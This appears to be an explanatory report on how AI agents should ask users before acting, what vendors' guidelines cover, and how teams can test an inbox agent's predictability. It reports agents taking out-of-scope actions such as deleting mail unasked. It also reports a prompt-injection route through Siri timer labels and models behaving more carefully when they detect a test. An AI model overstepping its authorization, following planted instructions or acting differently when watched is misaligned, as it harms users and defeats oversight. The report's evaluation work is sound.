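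In 864 simulated cases, Wang and colleagues' method cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible plan and 18% to 31% less than three standard rules for when to ask. However, they assume that the person always answers correctly, which isn't true if someone with six agents answers quickly just to clear the queue.

### Checking a long task

Horvitz's rule treats each decision separately, but an early mistake can spoil the steps that follow. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to tasks with many steps. In the paper's shopping task, the agent had an 87.5% chance of getting each of eight steps right, so the chance of a perfect run was 0.875⁸, or about 34%. The paper's method times the user's checks to minimise the total time spent confirming, looking for the first mistake and waiting for the agent to redo the work.

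In a test with 48 people and a simulated agent, tasks took an average of 229 seconds with scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end, and 39 people preferred the scheduled checks. Most of the benefit came from catching early mistakes, which cut task time by about 29%. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task slightly slower.

A more accurate agent would need fewer checks. The method counts only time, so it gives no reason to stop before a permanent deletion that takes a second. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for downsides other than lost time, and perhaps require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

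### Harm to people other than the user

The rule counts only the value to the user. Suppose a couple share a mailbox, and one of them asks the agent to delete everything from an airline. The agent may be certain that this person wants the mail gone, while the other still needs a booking. Asking the first person to confirm wouldn't help, because they would say yes.

A designer could also subtract the harm to other people, *h*, from the value of deleting the mail, which would then be at most V − h. If h is more than 10, no level of confidence about the user's wishes justifies deleting it. But the agent first has to realise that someone else is involved. Pochampally compared pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in only one respect. Making an action irreversible reduced how often models acted by 17 to 63 percentage points, but making the result visible to other people barely changed their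 behavior. This is weak evidence, because visibility to others isn't the same as harm to them and each comparison used only three families of scenarios, but it gives designers some reason not to rely on the model to notice the partner.

In a shared mailbox, a fixed rule would be safer. The agent could move mail to the bin at either person's request but require both to agree before emptying it.

### Asking only at risky moments

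If users' attention is scarce, an agent might do better to ask only at risky moments. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 450 people in the United States. Each participant provided real personal information, including things they didn't want to reveal to the others in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. An agent then wrote five messages in the chat on the participant's behalf.

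Some participants had to approve or edit every message. For others, the agent sent messages by itself and waited for approval only when a second AI model detected something sensitive. The rest could only watch. The researchers also varied whether the agent had all of the participant's information, only the parts they were willing to share, or none, which made nine groups of 50.

When the agent had all their information, people it consulted only at risky moments felt more in control, worried less about privacy and trusted the agent more than people who approved every message. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant approval tires people and shifts responsibility onto them. However, when the agent had no secrets to reveal, approving every message did best, with 86% of people feeling in control.

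Feeling in control is different from preventing leaks. Everyone whose agent had full access saw it write at least one thing they had marked as private:

| How the agent worked | Noticed a leak (of 50) | Removed something private (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| User approves every message | 31 | 30 |
| User approves only risky messages | 34 | 28 |
| User can only watch | 29 | Not possible |

Overall, 37% of these participants missed leaks of information they had listed shortly beforehand. Asking only at risky moments may have helped people notice leaks, but the difference was three people, and slightly fewer of the people asked this way removed anything. The experiment gives decent evidence that selective questions feel better, but little that they protect people better.

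The approach also depends on the detector. It raised three false alarms in 2,250 messages but missed 61 messages that contained private information, about one in six. The researchers replaced 11 participants whose agent had missed a leak without ever giving them a correct warning. The results therefore provide little evidence about people whose detector fails completely, who would have the least reason to suspect a problem.

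### Does an agent that varies its questions become harder to predict?

An agent that asks only some of the time is less predictable if users can't tell what determines when it asks. When an agent asks before every message, a user knows that nothing will go out without their approval. When it asks only about risky messages, each question is more informative, but silence could mean either that the message is harmless or that the agent missed a risk.

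*Designing AI agents that know when to step back*, an Amazon Science article from March 2026, describes a prototype that adjusts its level of oversight automatically. It monitors the difficulty of the task, its apparent risk and how comfortable the user seems. It adds explanations and approval steps when trust seems low, then quietly removes them. Testers disagreed sharply about how much of this they wanted. One found the most verbose setting visually tiring, while another liked its suggestions.

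Several testers didn't notice the adjustments until someone pointed them out, which the article takes as a sign that a well-adjusted system can feel seamless. That view is reasonable for explanations but worrying for approval steps. If the agent stops asking before it shares a file, the user needs to know, because they may be counting on that chance to catch a mistake.

Variation can also seem arbitrary when it follows the agent's true error rate. Zhou and colleagues found that participants thought filling a shopping cart was trivial and expected few checks, although agents often failed at it. The schedule correctly included more checks, but Zhou and colleagues warn that these could feel disruptive. A short reason such as "I often miss items that are out of stock, so please check the cart" would probably help.

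For the inbox, a sensible compromise is to let the agent vary whether it asks only where mistakes are easy to reverse. The user might not be able to predict whether it will ask before archiving a clothes shop's mail, but archiving is easy to undo. It should always ask before emptying the bin, however confident it is and however many agents are waiting. If it learns enough to stop asking about a sender, it should tell the user and offer to start asking again.

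In manual mode, LookOut could also show a red check mark whenever it *would* have acted on its own, and the user could hover over the icon to see what it would have done. An inbox agent could do the same for a week, marking each message it would have archived, binned or asked about. The user would then see how it would handle their own mail before deciding how much to let it do alone.

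## What do vendors' design guidelines require, and what do they leave out?

Designers can consult software companies' published guidelines on when an agent should ask the user and what its stop button should do. Microsoft, Adobe, Mistral, Google and Apple all say users should be able to see what an agent is doing, and all but Microsoft name occasions when it should get the user's approval. Adobe and Apple also recommend undo, but Microsoft, Mistral and Google leave it out of their main documents on agents.

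In 2019, Saleema Amershi and colleagues, including Horvitz, published Microsoft's list of 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction. The list covers a user's first encounter with a system, ordinary use, recovery from errors and use over time. Paimann, Valarini and Juhl (2026), in *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction*, point out that Amershi's team checked it against 20 commercial products, mainly for consumers. According to Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, the list shaped systems for bounded tasks such as recommendations and search. A bad film recommendation has no side effects, so the list could omit much of the guidance needed for systems whose actions do.

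### Advice, rules and promises

Companies publish several kinds of document about agents, and they differ in what happens when someone ignores them.

- Advice to designers describes what a good product would be like. Examples are Microsoft's *UX design for agents* and Adobe's *Designing trust for agentic AI in enterprise software*. Microsoft tells teams to use their best judgement, so a team that skips a principle has broken no rule.
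- Rules for model behavior, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, work mainly through training. A model can still break them in a particular case.
- Promises to users describe what a product does. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* and Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* are mostly of this kind. Users can check them against the product, and a company that breaks one risks complaints and perhaps legal trouble for misleading its customers.

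Some companies, such as Google, publish more than one kind of guideline. Google's People + AI Guidebook, as reproduced in Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), advises designers to consider the user's task and expertise, and the effort of steering the system, before deciding how much to leave to the user.

Apple goes further and builds a few of its rules into its developer tools. *Secure your app* (2026), an Apple talk for developers, explains how an app can let Siri perform actions such as deleting photos. Apple's standard definition of each action specifies whether the user must unlock the phone first. Developers can make that requirement stricter, but if they try to weaken it, they get an error and can't build the app. This is much stronger than advice, but it protects only against someone using a locked phone.

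Vendors' statements about user confirmation can promise less than they seem to. Google writes that its Gemini assistant "is designed to require" confirmation before purchases, which is weaker than saying it can't buy anything without confirmation. Mistral promises that no important action happens in a connected tool without the user's approval, but one approval can cover a whole kind of action.

### The guidelines norm by norm

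| | Microsoft | Adobe | Mistral | Google | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible status | Clearly visible at all times | More transparency as risk rises | Live to-do list for longer tasks, plus every tool call | Live progress view, and an indicator users can't dismiss | Progress reports from long background tasks |
| Stop control | Users decide when the agent is on or off | Users can override decisions | Stop button, with no guarantee | Users can turn features off | Optional code for cleaning up after a cancellation |
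| Undo | No rule | More reversibility as risk rises, but no method | No rule | No rule | Easy undo as a principle, and optional code for agents' actions |
| Consent | Contact the user if an action needs feedback | Checkpoints and previews as risk rises | Approval before any change, unless the user has allowed it in advance | Confirmation before purchases | Confirmation when the system judges an action risky |
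| Consistency | Familiar controls | Predictable behavior within each type of interface | No rule | No rule | Things that look the same should behave the same |
| Stated limits | Show uncertainty, and what the agent knows and can use | Show where users can intervene | List every function of a connected app | Access only to apps the user allows | Plan for wrong output, with disclaimers if they help |

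"No rule" means only that the company didn't include one in these documents. Gemini may well have a stop button, for example, but Google doesn't promise one here.

### When should the agent ask?

Mistral has the strictest rule. Its agent, Work, asks the user before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. The user can choose "Continue", "Decline" or "Always allow", which allows the same function for the rest of the session. A settings page also has a switch for each function of a connected app.

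These switches are more detailed than ChatGPT's permission levels, but they still apply to kinds of action. If a user clearing out an inbox gets tired of approving deletions and allows the delete function, the permission covers the airline's messages as well as the clothes shop's. Mistral sensibly advises keeping deletions on manual approval until the user trusts the connection. But Work shows its to-do list without waiting for approval, so the user has no set point to check the whole job before it starts.

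Google's promise is much narrower, mentioning confirmation only for purchases, and the inbox request doesn't involve one. Gemini might still ask before deleting mail or submitting an unsubscribe form, but nothing in this document guarantees it. Confirmation is easiest to agree on when money is involved, and Apple's older Siri guidance already required it for tasks with a financial impact.

Apple now decides case by case whether Siri needs the user's confirmation before acting. When Siri's model chooses an action, the system combines a fixed risk rating for that type of action with the current situation on the device. The rating is higher for actions that delete data, send it elsewhere or change shared content. If the combined risk is high, the system asks the user to confirm, and the action does not run if the user declines.

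Even setting a kitchen timer can be risky in some situations, so Apple doesn't exempt timers from confirmation entirely. A timer can have a text label, and an attacker who has planted instructions in something Siri reads could get them copied into that label. If the user later asks for a list of timers, the model reads the label and may follow the instructions.

Developers who build their own agents with Apple's tools have to write the check themselves. They can add a function that runs before every tool call, and if it reports an error, the tool doesn't run. This single check covers all the agent's tools, which is simpler and safer than adding a prompt to each.

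Apple designed these protections against outside attackers, and the talk barely covers agents that misunderstand their users. Asking the user before deleting mail would help in both cases. But the part of the risk score that depends on the situation might do less to protect the airline confirmations, because the agent misfiled them without an attacker's involvement. Users also can't see the score, so they may struggle to predict when Siri will ask.

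### The missing rule on undo

Microsoft's agent principles contain nothing about undoing an action. The closest principle is that users need some way to "view and control" what background agents do. Microsoft's 2019 list had a phase for errors, but the newer document groups its principles under space, time and core, and none of these covers what happens after a mistake. The omission is odd because Microsoft credits Amershi, who worked on the 2019 list, as a contributor to the newer principles.

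Mistral also leaves out undo, but it warns that if the user presses the stop button after an action has reached the outside system, they should "consider it as done". This is more useful than an unexplained "Cancel" button.

Google plans an activity history showing which AI assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. If Gemini moved messages in a user's inbox, the history would show that it had used the mail app, but not which messages it had moved. A user who noticed a week later that a booking confirmation was missing would find no record of that activity, because the history covers only the last 24 hours.

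Adobe asks for reversibility, and for more of it as tasks become riskier. But it also describes business decisions as "rarely reversible", so designers would struggle to provide undo where it is most needed, and Adobe offers no method for doing so. Part of the problem is that Adobe sometimes uses reversibility to mean a person taking back control from the agent, which doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

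Apple's guidelines are the most useful. *Principles of great design* (2026) recommends making it easy for people to undo any of their actions, and interrupting them only before a big mistake. The older *Undo and redo* guideline adds that people may not remember which action an undo will reverse, so the interface should help them predict the result. That is a good reason to label the inbox button "Restore 3,140 messages".

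Those two documents are about people's own actions. For actions an app makes available to Siri, Apple's *App Intents updates* (2026) lists separate pieces of code for undoing an action and for cleaning up after a cancelled one. The cancellation code can distinguish between a user stopping the action and the action running out of time. Apple's *App Intents* classes both as "add-on behaviors", which leaves them to the developer. A developer can therefore apparently offer deletion without undo, even though Apple's tools will not build an app that violates Apple's policy by letting a locked phone delete photos.

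Apple also doesn't collect its guidance on agents in one place. Its *Human Interface Guidelines*, the company's main reference for designers, has pages on generative AI, machine learning, Siri and undo, but none devoted to agents. In the forum thread *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked whether apps could get a record of what Siri had done, and what happens when a multi-step task partly fails. An Apple engineer replied that the session was about a different framework and suggested another forum. The security talk answers the developer's other questions, about confirmation and unlocking, but not the ones about records and partial failure.

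### Invisible and always visible

Microsoft wants agents to be "(mostly) invisible" but also wants their status "clearly visible at all times". It is also inconsistent about how invisible agents should be, calling them "occasionally invisible" in its summary and "largely invisible" in the heading of the detailed section.

The idea that the most profound technologies disappear into everyday life comes from Mark Weiser, a pioneer of ubiquitous computing. People can stop noticing a light switch because it does the same thing every time, but they still need to pay attention to an agent that decides for itself which mail is promotional.

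Designers can partly reconcile the two wishes. Microsoft lets an agent run unnoticed in the background as long as its actions appear in a dashboard or log. Google's solution is better for showing status. While Gemini operates an app, a small indicator stays at the top of the screen, and the user can open a live view of its progress. The indicator takes little attention, but it shows only that the agent is running. The user would have to open the live view to notice that the agent was binning the wrong messages.

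Adobe has a similar conflict because it wants several agents to "collaborate invisibly" behind one assistant, but also warns that hidden reasoning erodes trust. Paimann and colleagues work at SAP, a business software company with its own guidance on agents. They disagree with Adobe about hiding the agents, and one of their criteria is that people should always know which specialised agents are involved, even if they never deal with them directly. In their survey, 95% wanted to be able to add or remove such agents, which is difficult if the agents are invisible.

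Microsoft also calls consistency a foundation of every agent, while saying that agents should adapt and evolve through continuous use. It doesn't require them to tell users what has changed. Its concrete advice on consistency is to use familiar elements, such as a microphone icon for voice. These make the controls easier to recognise, but the agent may still treat the same email differently next month.

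### What the research-based lists add

Researchers have tried to produce more systematic lists. *ADEPTS* (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), a framework from Meta, defines six capabilities that users should find in an agent, including asking about unclear goals, reporting progress and revealing its plans. The framework is meant to specify what an agent should do and leave the interface to designers. Its safety principle applies "before and during execution", and none of the six capabilities covers undoing an action afterwards.

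Zhu and colleagues searched the ACM Digital Library, a large collection of computing research, for papers published since 2019 on the design of agents and human-agent interaction. They kept 106 of the 211 papers with full text and derived 14 principles from them for four stages: at first, during interaction, over time, and when things go wrong. Several principles, such as setting accurate expectations before first use and preventing unhealthy dependence, go beyond the vendors' advice.

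The three principles in the last stage mostly concern repairing a conversation or the user's trust, so they don't fill the gap on undo. The one on shared repair comes mainly from a study of who should adapt when a chatbot doesn't understand a phrase. Another advises agents to explain a mistake and acknowledge it, but neither principle covers reversing an action, such as restoring a deleted booking.

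Their principle on consistency tells designers to put consistency above accuracy, because people can learn to compensate for systematic errors but not for random ones. The evidence comes mainly from Sylvain Daronnat's experiments on people working with an agent in real time, including in a game, where they could presumably see an error and adjust for the next one. Those findings don't transfer well to an email agent. An agent that treats every airline message as promotional is consistent, but it may delete them all before the user notices the pattern. The Word toolbar experiment is also evidence against the principle, since accuracy generally helped people more than predictability did.

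Paimann and colleagues derived eight principles for agents at work from a workshop and seven earlier publications, then asked people to rank them. Human control came first, with 65% placing it in their top three and 40% ranking it highest. Reliability and safety followed, with 60% placing it in their top three. When asked about critical business decisions, 95% said a human must confirm before an agent takes one. In interviews, people gave examples such as spending above a set limit, choosing a supplier or making a decision that affects employees, but they didn't want to manage every step.

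Only 40% required that a human always remain accountable for what the agent does. People seem keener to have control than to be held accountable. The framework gives users the right to intervene, override or disengage the agent, but has no criterion for undo either.

### Three objections to design principles

Zhu and colleagues answer three objections to their list, one of which is that many of the studies behind it involved older, scripted agents. They reply that the principles reflect the relationship between people and agents, whatever the technology, and that more capable agents need them even more. Stronger agents do make control and recovery more important, but that doesn't show that a method that worked for a scripted chatbot will work for an agent with access to someone's mailbox.

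Another objection is that principles are too vague to guide engineers. Zhu and colleagues accept that principles alone are not enough, and suggest turning them into things a team can measure. For shared control, a team could check whether users can inspect, interrupt, override and redirect the agent. This is their best answer, because each of those checks has a yes-or-no result.

The remaining objection is that human control makes agents less efficient by reducing their autonomy. The reply is that the right amount of autonomy depends on the context, and that an agent which can hand over control or accept a correction is more useful in high-stakes work. That is surely right, but designers still have the difficult task of deciding which actions deserve an interruption.

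### How much testing is behind the guidelines?

Microsoft and Adobe write that they drew on user research, but neither document reports how many people took part or what they did. Mistral and Google describe their products without reporting any tests. In an Apple study, *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine agents and tested their conclusions with users. heise online's *Apple Study* reports that people preferred a less powerful but transparent agent to a powerful, opaque one. The study it describes closely resembles *Mapping the Design Space* and has the same numbers of practitioners and participants, so the two probably shouldn't count as separate evidence. Neither of Apple's talks for developers mentions this research.

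Zhu and colleagues tried out their principles with three expert evaluators rather than ordinary users. The evaluators spent about an hour and a half with each of nine products and rated how well it followed each principle, from −2 to +2. ChatGPT averaged +1.14, Claude Code +0.43, and Character.ai, a companionship app, −0.36. Preventing unhealthy dependence had the lowest average of the principles, at −1.22. Each rating in the published chart comes from one evaluator, and the team also used its evaluations to refine the principles. The exercise therefore shows that experts can apply the list and find problems with it, but not that people make fewer mistakes with a product that scores well.

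Paimann and colleagues asked people what they wanted from an agent, which doesn't show whether the principles work. They acknowledge that their workshop participants were few and had volunteered, and that people had to rank the principles even if they thought several were equally important. The percentages also need caution. If everyone chose three principles, the shares for all eight should total 300%, but the published shares for seven of them already total 310%.

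The survey's clearest result is that 95% of respondents want a human to confirm critical decisions. The survey did not measure how carefully people would review those decisions, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command when asked.

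## How can a team test whether its agent is predictable?

A team can run the same jobs many times and compare the results, count the steps that go beyond what the user authorised, and ask people to forecast what the agent will do. An agent that gives consistent results may still overstep, and even one that stays within its limits may baffle its users, so the team needs all three tests.

### Repeating and rewording the task

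If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If someone uses it to clear their inbox once a month, the chance of a year without a failure is 28%.

Suppose one agent fails a random tenth of its runs on every task. Another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%, but the second is much easier to use, because its user can learn which task to do themselves. To tell the two apart, a team has to repeat each task and report the share of tasks on which every run succeeds. Researchers write this measure as pass^k, where k is the number of runs per task. In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test on aircraft emergencies, two models had success rates of 58.9% and 59.4%, but the first succeeded in all three runs on 50.7% of the tasks and the second on 42.5%.

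If an agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten, a team can estimate its chance of succeeding five times in a row as the share of all possible sets of five runs, picked from the ten, that contain no failure. This is 126 sets out of 252, or 50%. For small samples, this estimate is better than 0.9⁵. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that raising the observed success rate to the fifth power gives an estimate that is too high on average.

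A team needs to vary a task's wording as well as repeat it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question came in four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries, four for each version.

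If errors occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time, so the errors must have clustered. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. When one of the 12 best models failed in a group of four versions, it usually failed on just one, so a team that tests a single wording could easily miss the one that fails.

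Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, so these scores probably understate the models' everyday reliability. But the models answered in one turn without tools, whereas an agent clearing an inbox makes hundreds of small judgements in one job, and any of them can spoil the result.

Consistency also needs a separate score from accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averages it over the tasks. A task scores 0 if half its runs succeed, 0.36 if four out of five do, and 1 if they all succeed or all fail, so the score is useful only alongside the success rate.

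They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The order is harmless for most of the inbox job, but it matters a great deal whether the agent lists the newsletters before or after it unsubscribes.

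Rabanser and colleagues also have a score called "predictability", but it measures how well calibrated an agent's confidence is, not whether a user can foresee what the agent will do.

### Counting out-of-scope actions

A team can test whether an agent stays within its authorization by giving it tasks that invite it to overstep. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which a user asks which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some of them. The deleted messages were just promotions, so the agent would pass a test that looked only for harm.

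In one study, each task specified three things before the run: the instruction, what counted as finishing the job, and which actions went beyond it. The study used 286 tasks built from 44 real cases and tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three agent programs. Agents took out-of-scope actions in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate was nearly the same among completed runs, at 19.1%, so finishing the job did not indicate that an agent had stayed within scope.

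Parts of this set-up are worth copying. The forbidden action has to be technically possible, or the test measures the agent's permissions rather than its judgement. The agent also has to be able to finish the job without overstepping, and to ask a simulated user questions. The run continues after the job is complete, because an agent may overstep then too.

Zhang and colleagues repeated 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and program. Agents finished the task within their limits in 75.7% of single runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6% of the sets of three. These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the tasks come from known cases of overreach and the test leaves out the controls that a product would add. The count also includes only actions on each task's list, so it misses overreach that nobody anticipated.

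The wording of the request can affect the test's result. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a paragraph stating exactly what it was allowed to touch. It overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the paragraph and in none with it. Few users write such a paragraph, so the test should use requests that lack one, such as "clean up my inbox".

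The program around the model matters just as much. In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one agent program and 27.7% in another. A team therefore can't rely on published results for its model and has to test the model inside its own product.

Qu and colleagues also checked their tests. They ran scripted cautious, moderate and overeager behavior through each scenario, and kept the scenario only if the overeager script set off more traps than the cautious one. This check takes little effort, and it is useful because a trap that catches every agent, or none, can't distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

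### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose an agent completes 300 staged runs without a violation. If its true violation rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a close approximation of this 95% upper limit.

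| Runs without a violation | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A rate of 1% may sound low, but a product that clears 100,000 inboxes a month would overstep in 1,000 of them.

The arithmetic also holds only if the runs are independent. A team could reach 300 runs by testing 30 mailboxes ten times each. But if some feature of the mailbox triggers the violation, the real sample is 30, and the violation rate could plausibly be as high as nearly 10%. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 0.025, when the correct figure was 0.073.

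Counting repeated runs of the same task as independent evidence can produce a false finding. Zhang and colleagues compared overreach that does direct harm with overreach that doesn't. The difference looked convincing with every run counted separately (p = 0.002), but could easily have been chance with each pair of tasks counted once (p = 0.12). Repeated runs show how consistent an agent is on tasks the team already has, while tests on new mailboxes show what it might do with the next customer's.

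No practical number of test runs can show that an agent's worst actions are rare enough, so those actions need a fixed limit instead. For example, showing that an agent permanently deletes mail less than once in 100,000 runs would take about 300,000 runs without such a deletion.

### Asking users to forecast the agent

None of these tests involves a user, and an agent can be consistent in a way that nobody expects. A team can test what people expect with forward simulation, a method from research on explanations of AI. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), each participant predicted an AI's decision in 20 cases and was scored on the share they got right. For the inbox, a team could show people the request and 20 messages, ask which ones will end up in the bin, and then run the agent. The team could also ask them about the agent's limits, such as whether it would ever give a website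 their phone number.

The score is easy to misread. If the agent bins 16 of the 20 messages, someone who always answers "bin" is right 80% of the time without understanding the agent, so about half the messages should be ones it keeps. The agent's inconsistency also limits the score. If it bins a certain message in seven runs out of ten, even the best forecaster can expect to be right only 70% of the time on that message.

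People can also predict an agent's behavior correctly for the wrong reasons. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), 8% of participants predicted at least 80% of an algorithm's behavior correctly, although their idea of its aim had little or nothing to do with the real one. The messages should therefore include awkward cases, like a booking confirmation sent from an address that normally sends offers. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a harder task, in which people change a detail of the case to get a different decision. For example, an inbox user might have to say what they would add to the request so that the agent keeps a concert ticket.

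A team should count bad surprises separately from other wrong predictions. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people who predicted a chatbot's character from its written instructions overestimated its good traits and underestimated its bad ones. If an agent's users are similarly optimistic, an average score would hide the errors that hurt them, which are the cases where they lost messages they expected to keep.

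### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

Many teams already have a number that seems to measure trust, which is how often users accept what the agent proposes. Yocco, in *Designing For Agentic AI*, sets a target of more than 85% of plans accepted without edits. But suppose two groups of users each see 100 plans, ten of them wrong:

| | Careful users | Users who click from habit |
|---|---|---|
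| Sound plans accepted (of 90) | 87 | 80 |
| Wrong plans accepted (of 10) | 1 | 8 |
| Acceptance rate | 88% | 88% |
| Wrong plans caught | 90% | 20% |

Both groups meet the target, so the acceptance rate doesn't distinguish them. Inattentive users can even score higher than careful ones. If 20% of the plans were wrong, users who caught every wrong plan could accept at most 80% and would miss the target, while users who accepted everything would score 100%. A rising rate is also ambiguous, because it could reflect a better agent or approval fatigue.

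Yocco suggests two checks besides acceptance. He would switch off automation for any task where users undo more than 5% of the actions. This is a sensible warning sign, though a low rate may only mean that nobody checked the actions. He also suggests hiding a plan and asking people ten seconds later to list its steps. This would identify people who hadn't read the plan, but not those who had misunderstood it.

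A team can test more directly whether people approve actions out of trust or habit by planting an error. The team inserts a known mistake into a plan or prompt, makes sure that approving it has no real effect, and counts how many people stop it, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command. The team also has to count the sound requests that people refuse, because Hossain and colleagues warn that an interface hasn't succeeded if it reduces unsafe approvals by making people reject everything. They also propose writing summaries that wrongly describe what an action will do, to see whether anyone checks the evidence behind them.

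Planted errors should be rare, or people will start looking for them.

### What staged tests can't show

A model may detect that it is in a test and behave more carefully than it would with a real user. Invented mailboxes often look artificial, with only a few dozen messages and one obvious trap. Volunteers' mailboxes, with private details replaced, would be more realistic, but the model might still detect the test. Staged tests without failures are therefore weaker evidence than the statistics alone would imply, and a team should compare the results with complaints and logs from real use.

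The simulated user in the study by Zhang and colleagues is unrealistic too. It knows what it wants, always replies and refuses every out-of-scope proposal, whereas real people sometimes change their minds, leave messages unanswered or agree to things they shouldn't.

Results also go out of date. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A product built on the older model would have switched to the newer one even if its team had changed nothing. Regular retesting can be cheap. *GardenBench* (2026) describes a set of general tests that costs less than $50 to run, so a team could repeat it every day.

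### A test plan for the inbox agent

For the inbox agent, a team could build 300 different test mailboxes. Each should contain all three traps: an airline that sends offers and bookings from one address, a newsletter whose unsubscribe form demands a phone number, and an almost full bin. If the team instead divided the traps evenly, one per mailbox, it would test each limit only 100 times, and finding no violations would still be consistent with a violation rate of 3%.

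| Question | Test | Sample | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the agent stay within its limits? | An ordinary request, with the forbidden actions technically possible | 300 mailboxes, one run each | Runs in which it sent mail, emptied the bin or gave out the phone number |
| Does it reach the same result? | The same job, repeated and reworded | 40 of the mailboxes, four wordings, three runs of each (480 runs) | Mailboxes in which all 12 runs removed the old promotions and kept every booking and receipt |
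| Does it act in the right order? | The logs of those 480 runs | No extra runs | Runs in which it listed the newsletters before unsubscribing |
| Can users forecast it? | People predict which messages it will bin | 50 people, 20 messages each | Correct forecasts, and messages lost unexpectedly |
| Do users catch its mistakes? | One planted error late in a session, with the airline's bookings among the mail to delete | 100 people | Errors caught, and sound requests refused |
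| Has it changed since release? | New mailboxes with the same traps | 50 runs a week | Any violation |

These samples are practical to run but give fairly rough estimates. If 36 of the 40 mailboxes pass, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 96%. With 100 people, the estimated share who catch the planted error is accurate to within about ten percentage points. The weekly check has a 92% chance of showing at least one violation if the violation rate has risen to 5%, but only a 39% chance if it has risen to 1%. The team should therefore repeat all 300 runs whenever the model, its instructions or its tools change.

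The team should first test the agent in a simulated copy of the product with the fixed limits switched off, to find out how often the agent would overstep if those limits failed. The team can then switch the limits back on and attempt each forbidden action directly.

The team should also set the pass marks before it sees any results. Afterwards, it is easy to explain away a rare failure, such as the agent emptying the bin in one run out of 300, especially when a launch is only a week away.
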